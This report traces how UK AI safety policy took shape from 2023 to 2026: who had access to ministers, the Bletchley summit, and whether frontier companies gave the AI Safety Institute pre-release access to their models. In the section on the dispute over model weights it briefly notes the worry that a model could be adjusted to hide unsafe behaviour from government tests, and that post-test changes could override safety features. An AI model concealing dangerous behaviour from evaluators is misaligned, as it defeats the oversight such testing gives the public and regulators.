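# AI companies and independent safety advocates: who shaped early UK AI safety policy?

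## What did the UK government decide in 2023, and who was trying to influence it?

British policy on AI safety, meaning the state's work to understand and reduce severe harm from advanced AI systems, took much of its present shape in 2023 under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. In March his government published a plan for AI regulation that barely mentioned extreme risks. By November it had committed £100 million to a team that studied such risks, hosted an international summit about them and turned the team into a permanent public body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models. Parliament passed no law requiring this testing, and companies take part by agreement.

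During those months, ministers heard warnings about extreme risk both from the companies that build the models, chiefly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from AI safety researchers and nonprofits with no such models to sell. It still matters which group did more to shape the policy, because AISI examines these companies' products.

### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a document that sets out what a government intends to do, usually before it asks Parliament for a law. Michelle Donelan, who ran the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented it on 29 March. It proposed no new law at first. Instead, it set out five principles for the development and use of AI in every sector: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability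 and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a decision and get a remedy for harm. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, and there would be no new regulator for AI. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty later for regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, but not if the arrangement worked well enough without one. They wrote that new legal requirements could hold back innovation.

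The plan regulated the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan argued that rules should depend on the use because summarising an article with a chatbot carries very different risks from taking medical advice from it. This approach works less well for foundation models, the large systems that developers train on vast amounts of data and other firms adapt to many tasks. The UK government admitted that the language models behind products like ChatGPT were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product that relied on it. It still judged specific action "premature". At most, it raised the possibility of tracking the computing power that developers use to train large models and requiring them to report any model over a certain size.

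Most of the harms Donelan's department had in mind were already happening, including damage to physical and mental health, loss of privacy, and discrimination. In one worked example, a fictional recruitment firm's software might screen out people from groups that employers had historically passed over. Existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, came up in a text box about a planned central unit for assessing risk. The government listed it there, with AI-assisted biological threats, among the "high impact but low probability" risks that the unit would monitor.

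### A taskforce changes its purpose

The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March, in an update of its foreign and defence policy. On 24 April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak and Donelan announced its funding and gave it largely economic work. It would build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, and spend the money on infrastructure for them and on procurement for public services. Safety mattered to this plan chiefly because the public and business would not adopt systems they did not trust, although Donelan also called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop. Matt Clifford, who chaired the state's agency for high-risk research, advised on the design while ministers looked for someone to lead the taskforce.

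The emphasis then changed fast. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at No 10, the prime minister's office. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Five days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he told technology firms that with the Taskforce's £100 million Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". Ministers had earmarked that money in April for infrastructure and procurement. He also announced that the three companies had promised the government early or priority access to their models.

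On 18 June, the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and co-written an annual survey of AI research and business since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and a key focus of his first months would be safety research ahead of the summit. As a condition of the role, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, which were the investments most likely to bias him.

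Between April and September 2023, the government moved safety ahead of growth in its priorities for the Taskforce, but it did not drop growth. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September, ministers still expected the Taskforce to strengthen British AI capability and deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. The government had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and ministers said the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk from frontier AI. The government used that term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

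### The summit and the institute

The government chose to hold the summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Bletchley Park (2023) announced in August that governments, leading AI companies and research experts would meet there on 1 and 2 November. Ministers then published five objectives: to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree a process for international cooperation on them, settle what safety measures individual organisations should take, find areas for joint research, including on how to evaluate models, and show the good that safe AI could do. The summit would deal with risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse, such as easier access to information that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would largely leave out problems such as discriminatory recruitment software,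 which needs no frontier model.

Sunak launched AISI on the second day of the summit. Ministers described it in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* as the Taskforce made permanent, with Hogarth still as chair. It would test new frontier models before and after release, so that developers were not "marking their own homework". Its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to what the government called the most unlikely but extreme risk, the complete loss of human control over AI. This was wider than the summit's agenda and restored some of the present harms that had dominated the white paper.

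More than 400 individuals and organisations responded to the consultation on the white paper. In September, ministers promised a reply by the end of the year, late enough to take account of the summit. The reply, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, did not appear until February 2024. By then ministers could point to AISI, which they called the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world, but they did not introduce a bill.

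### The groups around the policy

The companies that develop frontier models had a good deal to offer a British prime minister. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both opened offices there in May 2023. Only these companies could let the government examine their models before public release. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported in June that all the major AI laboratories were pushing for some degree of regulation, though it was unclear how much they wanted and who would bear the burden. Those details matter because a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the rules that burden it least.

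Independent safety advocates are the researchers, think tanks and nonprofits that press for action on severe AI risks and do not sell frontier models, though the independence of some is open to question. Two examples from 2023 are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks. A researcher on a programme that CSER ran jointly with another institute found it "encouraging" that the risk unit planned in the white paper would cover existential risks, and hoped to advise the government on it. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR welcomed what it took to be a recognition that foundation models might need different rules from AI products for a single sector. Both were reading a lot into short passages in the white paper.

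Rights and ethics groups make up a third camp, which includes privacy and equality campaigners, trade unions, and academics who study how automated decisions affect people now. They worry about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, and many of them suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from these problems. The March white paper was closer to their agenda than the November summit was, so they appear to have lost ground between the two, which hints at whose concerns No 10 was increasingly listening to.

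The government also had its own aims. Sunak wanted economic growth and wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start a technology company. He also said he wanted it to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, an ambition he may have formed without any lobbying. He had career civil servants and special advisers, the political appointees who serve a minister personally and normally leave office with him. He also brought in outsiders such as Hogarth and Clifford, who became his representative for the summit. Parliament could try to influence policy through its select committees, cross-party groups of members who question ministers and outside witnesses and publish recommendations that the government can decline.

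### One outcome, several possible causes

It is hard to tell who shaped the policy because companies and safety advocates warned of extreme risk at the same time. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, mentioned both a warning from dozens of experts a week earlier that AI could endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons, and Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives. Either or both could have influenced him, but so could other things. The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had discussed AI at Hiroshima in May, and Sunak had his own reasons for wanting a summit in Britain.

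If Britain would have held the summit even without the three companies' warnings about extreme risk that spring, those warnings made little difference to the decision, however much the companies liked it. The same test applies to the advocates. Nobody can rerun the year without one of the groups, and the fact that both were pleased with the result is equally consistent with either group, both or neither having influenced it. The white paper also had something to please each group. Industry had strongly supported starting without legislation, according to the UK government, and safety researchers were glad of the lines on existential risk and foundation models.

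The government announced the Taskforce in March, so neither the chief executives' visit in May nor the experts' warning a week later can explain why it exists. They might explain why it turned towards safety in June. But the public events may well have followed private conversations that do not appear in a published timeline.

Official documents also give conflicting impressions of who had influence. The government's publicity suggests that companies dominated. When it announced the summit, it printed endorsements from five people outside government, all of whom spoke for companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty. The launch of AISI drew praise from the heads or senior executives of seven technology companies, along with foreign governments, universities and trade bodies. The government quoted no safety nonprofit or rights group on either occasion.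 But the Taskforce's advisory board, which ministers named in September, was less tied to the companies. The UK Parliament statement lists seven members, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, another security official from the centre of government, a former head of Britain's medical colleges and two prominent researchers on AI risk, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. It lists none of the seven as an employee of a frontier company. The board is a better guide to whose advice the government wanted, since press offices look for well-known people who will praise an announcement, but it does not show whose advice the government took.

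### AISI in December 2026

AISI was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and in October 2026 the government pledged another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, Sunak's Labour successor, as prime minister. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Burnham broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. He also created an "AI Taskforce" there, a new strategy team separate from the 2023 taskforce. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that on 30 November he cited a letter in which the institute told a parliamentary committee that its staff believed, with high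 uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

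## What access did the company chiefs have to Downing Street?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak together at No 10 on 24 May 2023. He had already met OpenAI and DeepMind separately that year. The official lists of his 2023 meetings include no AI safety nonprofits. On paper, the companies had much better access to the prime minister than the advocates did, but the lists are sparse, and the fullest account of the May meeting has a problem with its dates.

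### The meeting of 24 May 2023

The Reuters report *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) named the visitors as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, joined them.

The joint statement that the UK government published that day is cautious. Sunak and the chiefs discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", along with safety measures and "voluntary actions that labs are considering", which they did not specify. The chiefs agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, and Sunak repeated the white paper's line that regulation should be agile and keep pace with the technology. The statement does not mention a new law, a summit or government access to models.

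TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a much livelier account 20 months later, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. The conversation began politely, with what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to Britain's planned summit and got each of them to agree that the government could test their latest models before release.

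If this is right, the prime minister raised the risks and the companies made the concession, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that three company bosses frightened him into action. But TIME did not identify its two sources, and anyone from the government side would have had a reason to describe Sunak as taking the lead. The surprise is also a little odd. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) gives the purpose of the meeting as "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development", and Sunak had discussed much the same subject with DeepMind a month before, so Hassabis, at least, should have expected it to come up.

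The agreement on testing has better support, because Sunak announced it in public on 12 June, less than three weeks later.

### The declaration that Sunak asked about

According to TIME, Sunak wanted to know why the chiefs had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. The well-known statement making that comparison appeared on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised it, and all three chiefs signed. The government's summit announcement of 7 June also dated the experts' warning to the week before. Ebrahimi's *Sunak discusses rules to limit risk of AI with tech leaders*, published on the evening of the meeting, mentioned warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and from Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, who was worried about jobs. It mentioned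 no declaration about pandemics or nuclear war. Sunak therefore could not have learned of the 30 May statement from the news before he met the chiefs.

Sunak may have seen an early copy of the statement. People who organise a public statement usually collect the most important signatures before they publish it, so the chiefs could easily have signed by 24 May. The organisers, a signatory or one of Sunak's advisers could then have shown him the text. In that case a nonprofit wrote the words that worried him, but he took them seriously at least partly because the chiefs had signed them, so it would be misleading to credit either group alone. Somebody close to the statement would also have had access to No 10 before the statement was public.

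Alternatively, he may have been asking about a different document. The obvious candidate is an open letter from March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training large AI systems, which many in the industry dismissed as unenforceable, as Perrigo reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). It is a poor match because none of the three chiefs had signed it and it did not rank AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A private document might fit better. If the chiefs had written down their fears for the government before they came, the companies would deserve more of the credit for alerting Sunak, but nobody has produced such a paper.

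TIME's sources may also have misremembered. The 30 May statement became famous almost at once, and Sunak hosted Google DeepMind for dinner at No 10 on 12 June. Someone recalling that spring more than a year later could easily have misdated a question from June to May. If so, it would still be unclear who had alerted whom before the meeting. The timing of the summit invitation and the promise of access would also be somewhat less certain, because both come from the same account and neither is in the joint statement.

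An early copy seems the most likely explanation, though this is still a guess. It fits how such statements are put together and doesn't require TIME's sources to have been wrong. The joint statement establishes that existential threats came up on 24 May, but not who raised them.

Hinton also spoke to ministers about the dangers that month, before the chiefs did. Smith and Jonathan Berry, the junior minister for AI, both met him on 10 May, according to the meetings list from DSIT (2023), two weeks before Smith attended the meeting with the three chiefs on 24 May. On 18 May Hinton met Alex Burghart, a minister at the Cabinet Office, and the Cabinet Office (2023) recorded the purpose as "Discuss AI risks". Advocates also had contacts inside No 10, which the ministerial lists do not cover.

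### What ministers' meeting lists record

British government departments publish quarterly lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry gives a date, a name and a few words about the purpose. Four of Sunak's entries for 2023 include at least one of the three frontier companies.

OpenAI was the first of the companies to meet Rishi Sunak, on 13 February 2023. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) records a discussion of how public services could use AI and a demonstration of a multimodal language model, which can handle material such as images as well as text. The stated purpose does not mention risk. OpenAI announced GPT-4, a multimodal model, four weeks later.

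Sunak met DeepMind next, on 24 April, to discuss "the opportunities and risks" of frontier AI and Britain's role in developing it. This is the first entry of the year that records him discussing the risks of AI with anyone outside government. His government announced the Taskforce's funding the same day. The joint meeting came a month later. The last of the four entries is the dinner on 12 June, the day Sunak announced the access pledge. Google DeepMind was one of 32 listed guests, most of them technology firms and investors.

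The number rises to six if it includes Alphabet, the American company that owns Google DeepMind. Two days after the joint meeting, Sunak met Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at a government campus in Darlington, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). Sunak's meetings list records the subjects of their meeting as the white paper, "regulatory guardrails" and Google's investments in Britain. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* lists another meeting with Alphabet on 27 July, about AI, competition in digital markets and the online safety bill.

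Sunak did discuss AI safety with some nonprofits. He spoke to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, on 6 September. On 30 October, he spoke to the investment firm Citadel and to Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024). Neither nonprofit specialised in AI safety, and Schmidt Futures had ties to the industry through Schmidt.

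The pattern was similar at DSIT, where the technology secretary (Donelan, then Smith, then Donelan again) had seven listed one-to-one meetings with the three companies between April and December. The technology secretary also met Hinton in May and Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, on 17 October.

| | Entries in Sunak's lists, January to December 2023 | One-to-one meetings with the technology secretary, April to December 2023 |
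|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 |
| AI safety nonprofits | 0 | 0 |
| Hinton and Bengio | 0 | 2 |

The three companies' figures for Sunak add up to six because the joint meeting appears once for each of them.

The contrast was sharpest on 29 August, when, according to DSIT, Donelan met Anthropic separately and held one roundtable for eight other organisations. These included CLTR, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research nonprofit in Oxford), the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the social effects of AI) and the Trades Union Congress, so safety advocates had to share a meeting with people worried about present harms. Another safety group, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, appears once in the autumn, at a roundtable with more than 100 other participants, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

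Safety nonprofits did attend government meetings on other subjects. CSER and CLTR both went to the first meeting of a government biosecurity council in September, as did DeepMind. Rights and consumer groups had slightly better access on AI itself. According to DSIT (2024), Berry met the consumer group Which? and the data campaigners Connected by Data separately on 30 October, two days before the summit. But in the ten days up to then, he had also held separate meetings about the summit with 20 companies, including xAI, Mistral and Palantir. Businesses of all kinds found it easier to see a minister alone than nonprofits did.

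All these counts are minimums. One of Berry's AI meetings in September is listed without an organisation, and DSIT left out the 24 May meeting even though Smith was there. The oldest list in DSIT's data catalogue starts in April 2023, too late to show whom its ministers met while finishing the white paper.

### Bletchley and the later agreements

At the summit in November, the heads of the leading AI companies sat with delegates from 27 governments. Altman and Elon Musk were there, and on the eve of the event Donelan addressed the industry at a reception in Google DeepMind's headquarters, as Perrigo reported. Select members of civil society also attended, including Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, though some of them complained that there were too few civil society members. Campaigners from Pause AI, who wanted to halt the training of more powerful models, were outside the front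 gate.

Sunak's official list for those months includes Musk's companies, on the second day of the summit, but none of the three frontier companies. Yet Altman was at Bletchley, where Sunak announced that AI companies had agreed to early testing. An official list can evidently omit some of the year's most important contact.

The companies kept their access afterwards. On 8 April 2024, Sunak met OpenAI about AI safety, according to the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2024* (2024). He also met Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, that day about Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to the safety of AI models.

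Access continued after Labour won the election that summer. Anthropic asked for a meeting with Starmer and his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and met Kyle every month in the first quarter of 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025). They discussed future summits, AI's energy needs and the government's AI plans. At one meeting, Kyle explained why he was renaming AISI.

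The Labour government also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These are statements of intent without legal force. They dealt mostly with economic growth and using the companies' AI in public services, but also covered cooperation on safety. They came far too late to explain what Sunak did in 2023, but they made the companies' relationship with the state more formal. They also gave ministers another reason to stay on good terms with firms whose products AISI was examining.

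### What the public record leaves out

Britain's statutory register of lobbyists would have shown little of the companies' access to Downing Street. Under a 2014 law, consultant lobbyists must register if clients pay them to contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each department. People who lobby for their own employer are exempt. Altman could therefore visit No 10, and OpenAI's policy staff could write to ministers every week, without appearing on the register. The same exemption covers staff at a think tank such as CLTR.

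Meetings with special advisers are another gap in the published record. These advisers can matter more than junior ministers because they see the prime minister or a secretary of state every day. But DSIT's entries for its advisers in the summer of 2023 are either blank or list meetings with journalists. By early 2024, the relevant column in DSIT's return was headed "Name of Senior media figure" (DSIT, 2024). A special adviser could meet Anthropic or a safety researcher without the public learning of it.

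The published lists also left out most civil servants. In 2023 DSIT (2023) listed meetings at permanent secretary level, and Defra (2023), the environment department, labelled its column "Permanent Secretary Only". By the start of 2024 DSIT (2024) was listing meetings for "senior officials", but the decisions about the Taskforce and the summit had already been made. Hogarth and Clifford were neither ministers nor permanent secretaries, so the lists for those two groups did not cover their own conversations with companies and researchers. These gaps probably hide more of the advocates' contact than the companies', because a chief executive tends to meet a minister and appear in the list, while a researcher is more likely to speak to an adviser or take a job in the Taskforce.

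Even when a meeting is listed, a description such as "To discuss AI" doesn't show what anyone asked for or how the minister answered. Some meetings leave no official note. Byline Times' *Sunak's Private Meetings With Murdochs and Right-Wing Editors Were Purely 'Social'* (2024) reported that Sunak met media owners and editors with no civil servants present and no minutes taken. These meetings were with the press, not AI companies, but they show that a prime minister can keep the content of a listed meeting private.

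Anyone who wants more information can file a freedom of information request. In April 2025 someone requested information about Kyle's listed meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others. DSIT took about two months to reply and released only part of it (DSIT, 2025). Redacted papers on Kyle's meetings with Anthropic were also released through a freedom of information request.

### Access and influence

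Meetings give companies a chance to persuade ministers, but the number of meetings is a poor guide to whether they succeed. Salesforce, which sells business software, had three one-to-one meetings about AI with Berry in 2023, as many as Anthropic or DeepMind had with the technology secretary. Yet Salesforce is unlikely to have shaped policy on frontier AI as much as they did. The frontier companies met more senior ministers, and the government needed access to their models.

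This need for access makes it harder to tell who was influencing whom. In TIME's account of 24 May, Sunak was the one making requests. The government may have been making requests at many of the later meetings too, since it had to talk to the companies that build frontier AI to hold a summit on it. Five of the seven meetings with the technology secretary took place after Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Those five could have affected the summit's agenda or the terms of testing, but they cannot have caused the turn towards safety.

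People can also attend a meeting and have little influence over its decisions. Vidushi Marda, a delegate at Bletchley from the nonprofit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

The best evidence for company influence is the order of events in the spring. DeepMind discussed the risks of frontier AI with Sunak on 24 April, Donelan met DeepMind and Anthropic over the next three days, and by 12 June Sunak was describing the Taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety. One would expect this sequence if the companies had changed his mind. But Hinton also met three ministers in those seven weeks, and no published record shows what DeepMind asked Sunak to do.

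## What did the companies promise in June 2023, and what did they deliver?

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models. By the following April, only Google DeepMind had reportedly let AISI test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic followed later in 2024, and testing before release then became fairly common. But each company has since reportedly launched at least one important model that AISI had not tested first, which was legal.

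### The pledge of 12 June 2023

Sunak told London Tech Week that the companies had agreed to provide "early or priority access to models", which officials would use for research and for work on safety. This, he said, would help the government build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and understand the technology's opportunities and risks.

He said only "models", so a company could provide one and withhold the next without clearly breaking its word. "Early" suggests access before public release, but "or priority" could mean only that the government would be first in line on launch day. He also did not say whether officials could examine a model's inner workings or only exchange messages with it. He named no consequence for a model that did badly in a test or for a company that never supplied a model. Since the stated purpose was research, a company could let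 the government test a model, hear that it was dangerous and release it anyway.

According to TIME, the company chiefs agreed at the May meeting at No 10 to give access to their models before release. That was a firmer commitment than the "early or priority" access Sunak announced three weeks later. Officials had negotiated the announced wording with the companies, so it may have been the most that all three would accept in public.

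The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out a week later that nobody knew what the companies would share. It also warned that, without a legal framework already in place, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their own technology.

### The dispute over model weights

According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant after Sunak had announced it. The biggest unknown was whether Britain would get the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, or a connection to a model that stayed on the company's computers. With the weights, the government could have run the model on its own secure machines, studied it without the developer, and asked it about nuclear secrets or biological weapons without any company being able to watch.

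The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand them too, including undemocratic ones. These objections were serious, and a safety researcher might share some of them, because each extra copy of a dangerous model increases the risk of theft.

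Officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request, which they privately conceded had been a mistake. TIME called the episode an early lesson in "where the real power lay". Officials had decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them and risking the access they already had.

The government gave up something it had decided it did not need, which weakens the episode as evidence of the companies' power. But the decision limited what AISI could learn. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME in January 2025 that AISI would need many more resources to rule out dangerous behaviour with more confidence, and that at the current level of access, some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies. AISI also lacked the expertise and equipment to study weights properly at that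 point. Irving said it would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights later.

If AISI ran its tests on a company's computers, the company could read the questions. Some researchers worried that the company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information into the models.

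AISI worked around the limit it had accepted by testing for the same skills on harmless subjects. Irving gave the example of a model that can give detailed advice on designing experiments with a harmless virus. Such a model can do the same for a dangerous virus, so the tester never has to mention the dangerous one. This compromise was more balanced than the dispute over weights, although TIME did not mention any way for AISI to check that the companies kept no logs.

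Chat access has other limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation, inside and outside companies. Testers usually sent prompts to a model through a software connection and could not inspect its training data, which made it hard to know whether the tests had missed dangerous abilities. Developers could also change a model after the test. A small adjustment can override a safety feature, so a good result for the version AISI tested may not apply to the version released to the public.

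### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" and would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a UK government press release from the same day, called the agreement "historic".

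The published text is much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, the host's summary of a session's outcomes. It lists ten companies as participants: the three that made the June pledge, plus Amazon Web Services, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment, and shared an "ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company commits in the text to giving a particular model to a particular government.

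The text also divided the work in a way that did not favour Britain. Developers were responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated the frontier models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic meant the United States. Governments elsewhere were still responsible for protecting their citizens from models in use there. All the governments planned to share test results with one another where they could do so safely. On a strict reading, AISI could expect to hear about an American model from its American counterpart, but had no right to test it first.

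The two company chiefs quoted in the government's press release were just as careful, and neither said that his company would hand over its next model. Hassabis said he was excited to see AISI launch. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it and said that governments needed the capacity to measure what models could do. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was blunter in the same release, saying that voluntary commitments were good but would not be meaningful without more accountability.

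Many well-informed people thought the companies had committed themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give AISI their latest models ahead of release. The Center for AI Safety also wrote of commitments in its newsletter that spring. Readers challenged this in the comments. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the summit session, with its text "devoid of specific commitments". Another noted that the companies had not disputed the agreement's existence when journalists asked, and thought they had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and then violated its spirit. The newsletter's opening paragraph was then rewritten to describe the evidence more clearly.

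The companies' silence is some evidence that they made a promise, since a firm that had promised nothing could easily have said so when accused of breaking its word. But they also had a reason not to contradict a prime minister in public while they were still negotiating with his officials, and Sunak had every reason to make the result of his summit sound as firm as possible. Most likely, the companies agreed in conversation to testing before release and never settled the details. If so, it was fair to complain later that they hadn't acted in good faith, but nobody has produced a written promise that a company broke.

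### Missing access in spring 2024

In April 2024, POLITICO reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to a model before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model according to the Center for AI Safety, without giving AISI time to test it. OpenAI and Meta had not shared the new models they were about to release.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told POLITICO that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and that Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. Meta said it was an American company and should only have to deal with American rules. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. People at the AI companies also worried that testing might leak trade secrets or delay a launch.

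Some of these replies fit the promises better than others. Clark's difficulty was probably real, since AISI was only five months old and still building its tests. But his company had known since June 2023 that the government wanted access, and it chose its own release date. Meta had a better excuse, because it had not joined the June pledge and the Bletchley text gave the United States the main responsibility for American models. Fear of delay is the weakest reply from companies that had welcomed outside testing, because testing before release is only useful if a bad result can delay the release.

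POLITICO relied on anonymous sources, but later evidence supports its finding about Google DeepMind. In January 2025 TIME reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. Two of them said the test found no significant risks that were not already known.

The report caused some alarm in Parliament. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee asked the government to list the models that AISI had tested before release, say what the developers had changed as a result, and name any developers that had refused access. Members of Parliament were apparently no surer than anyone else what the companies had agreed to. According to Computer Weekly, the committee described a refusal as a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but the committee's press notice, carried by Wired-Gov, left out the word "reported" and presented the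 agreement as fact.

### AISI's access from 2024 to 2026

Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave AISI access to a model before its release, and access has been intermittent since. The government publishes no complete list of these cases, so the table shows only those with some public evidence.

| Model | Company | Year of release | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Yes |
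| Claude 3 | Anthropic | 2024 | Reportedly not |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2024 | Yes |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Reportedly not |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Yes, according to a question in Parliament |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2026 | Reportedly not, at the White House's request |
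| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 2026 | Reportedly not, at the White House's request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | Yes |

According to TIME, AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch. By December 2025 the total was more than 30, according to AISI's report on trends in frontier AI, cited in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025). These totals are a poor measure of whether the companies kept their promises, because AISI can test a publicly available model without the company's cooperation. The number tested before release would be a better measure, but the government does not publish it. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, a phrase close to Sunak's and no more precise.

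Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative company in 2024, but it was the one that drew criticism in 2025. That March, it launched a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. It published a six-page model card three weeks later. In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter about this, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google and other companies had promised there to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped to test them. Google had refused to confirm whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

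Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It said its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google did not say when AISI had tested the model. According to a separate TIME report on the letter, AISI did not have access before release.

The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Without such a definition, a company can release a model to the public as a "preview", test it while people are using it, and truthfully say that testing came before the final release. They also asked Google to name the agencies that tested each model and give the dates.

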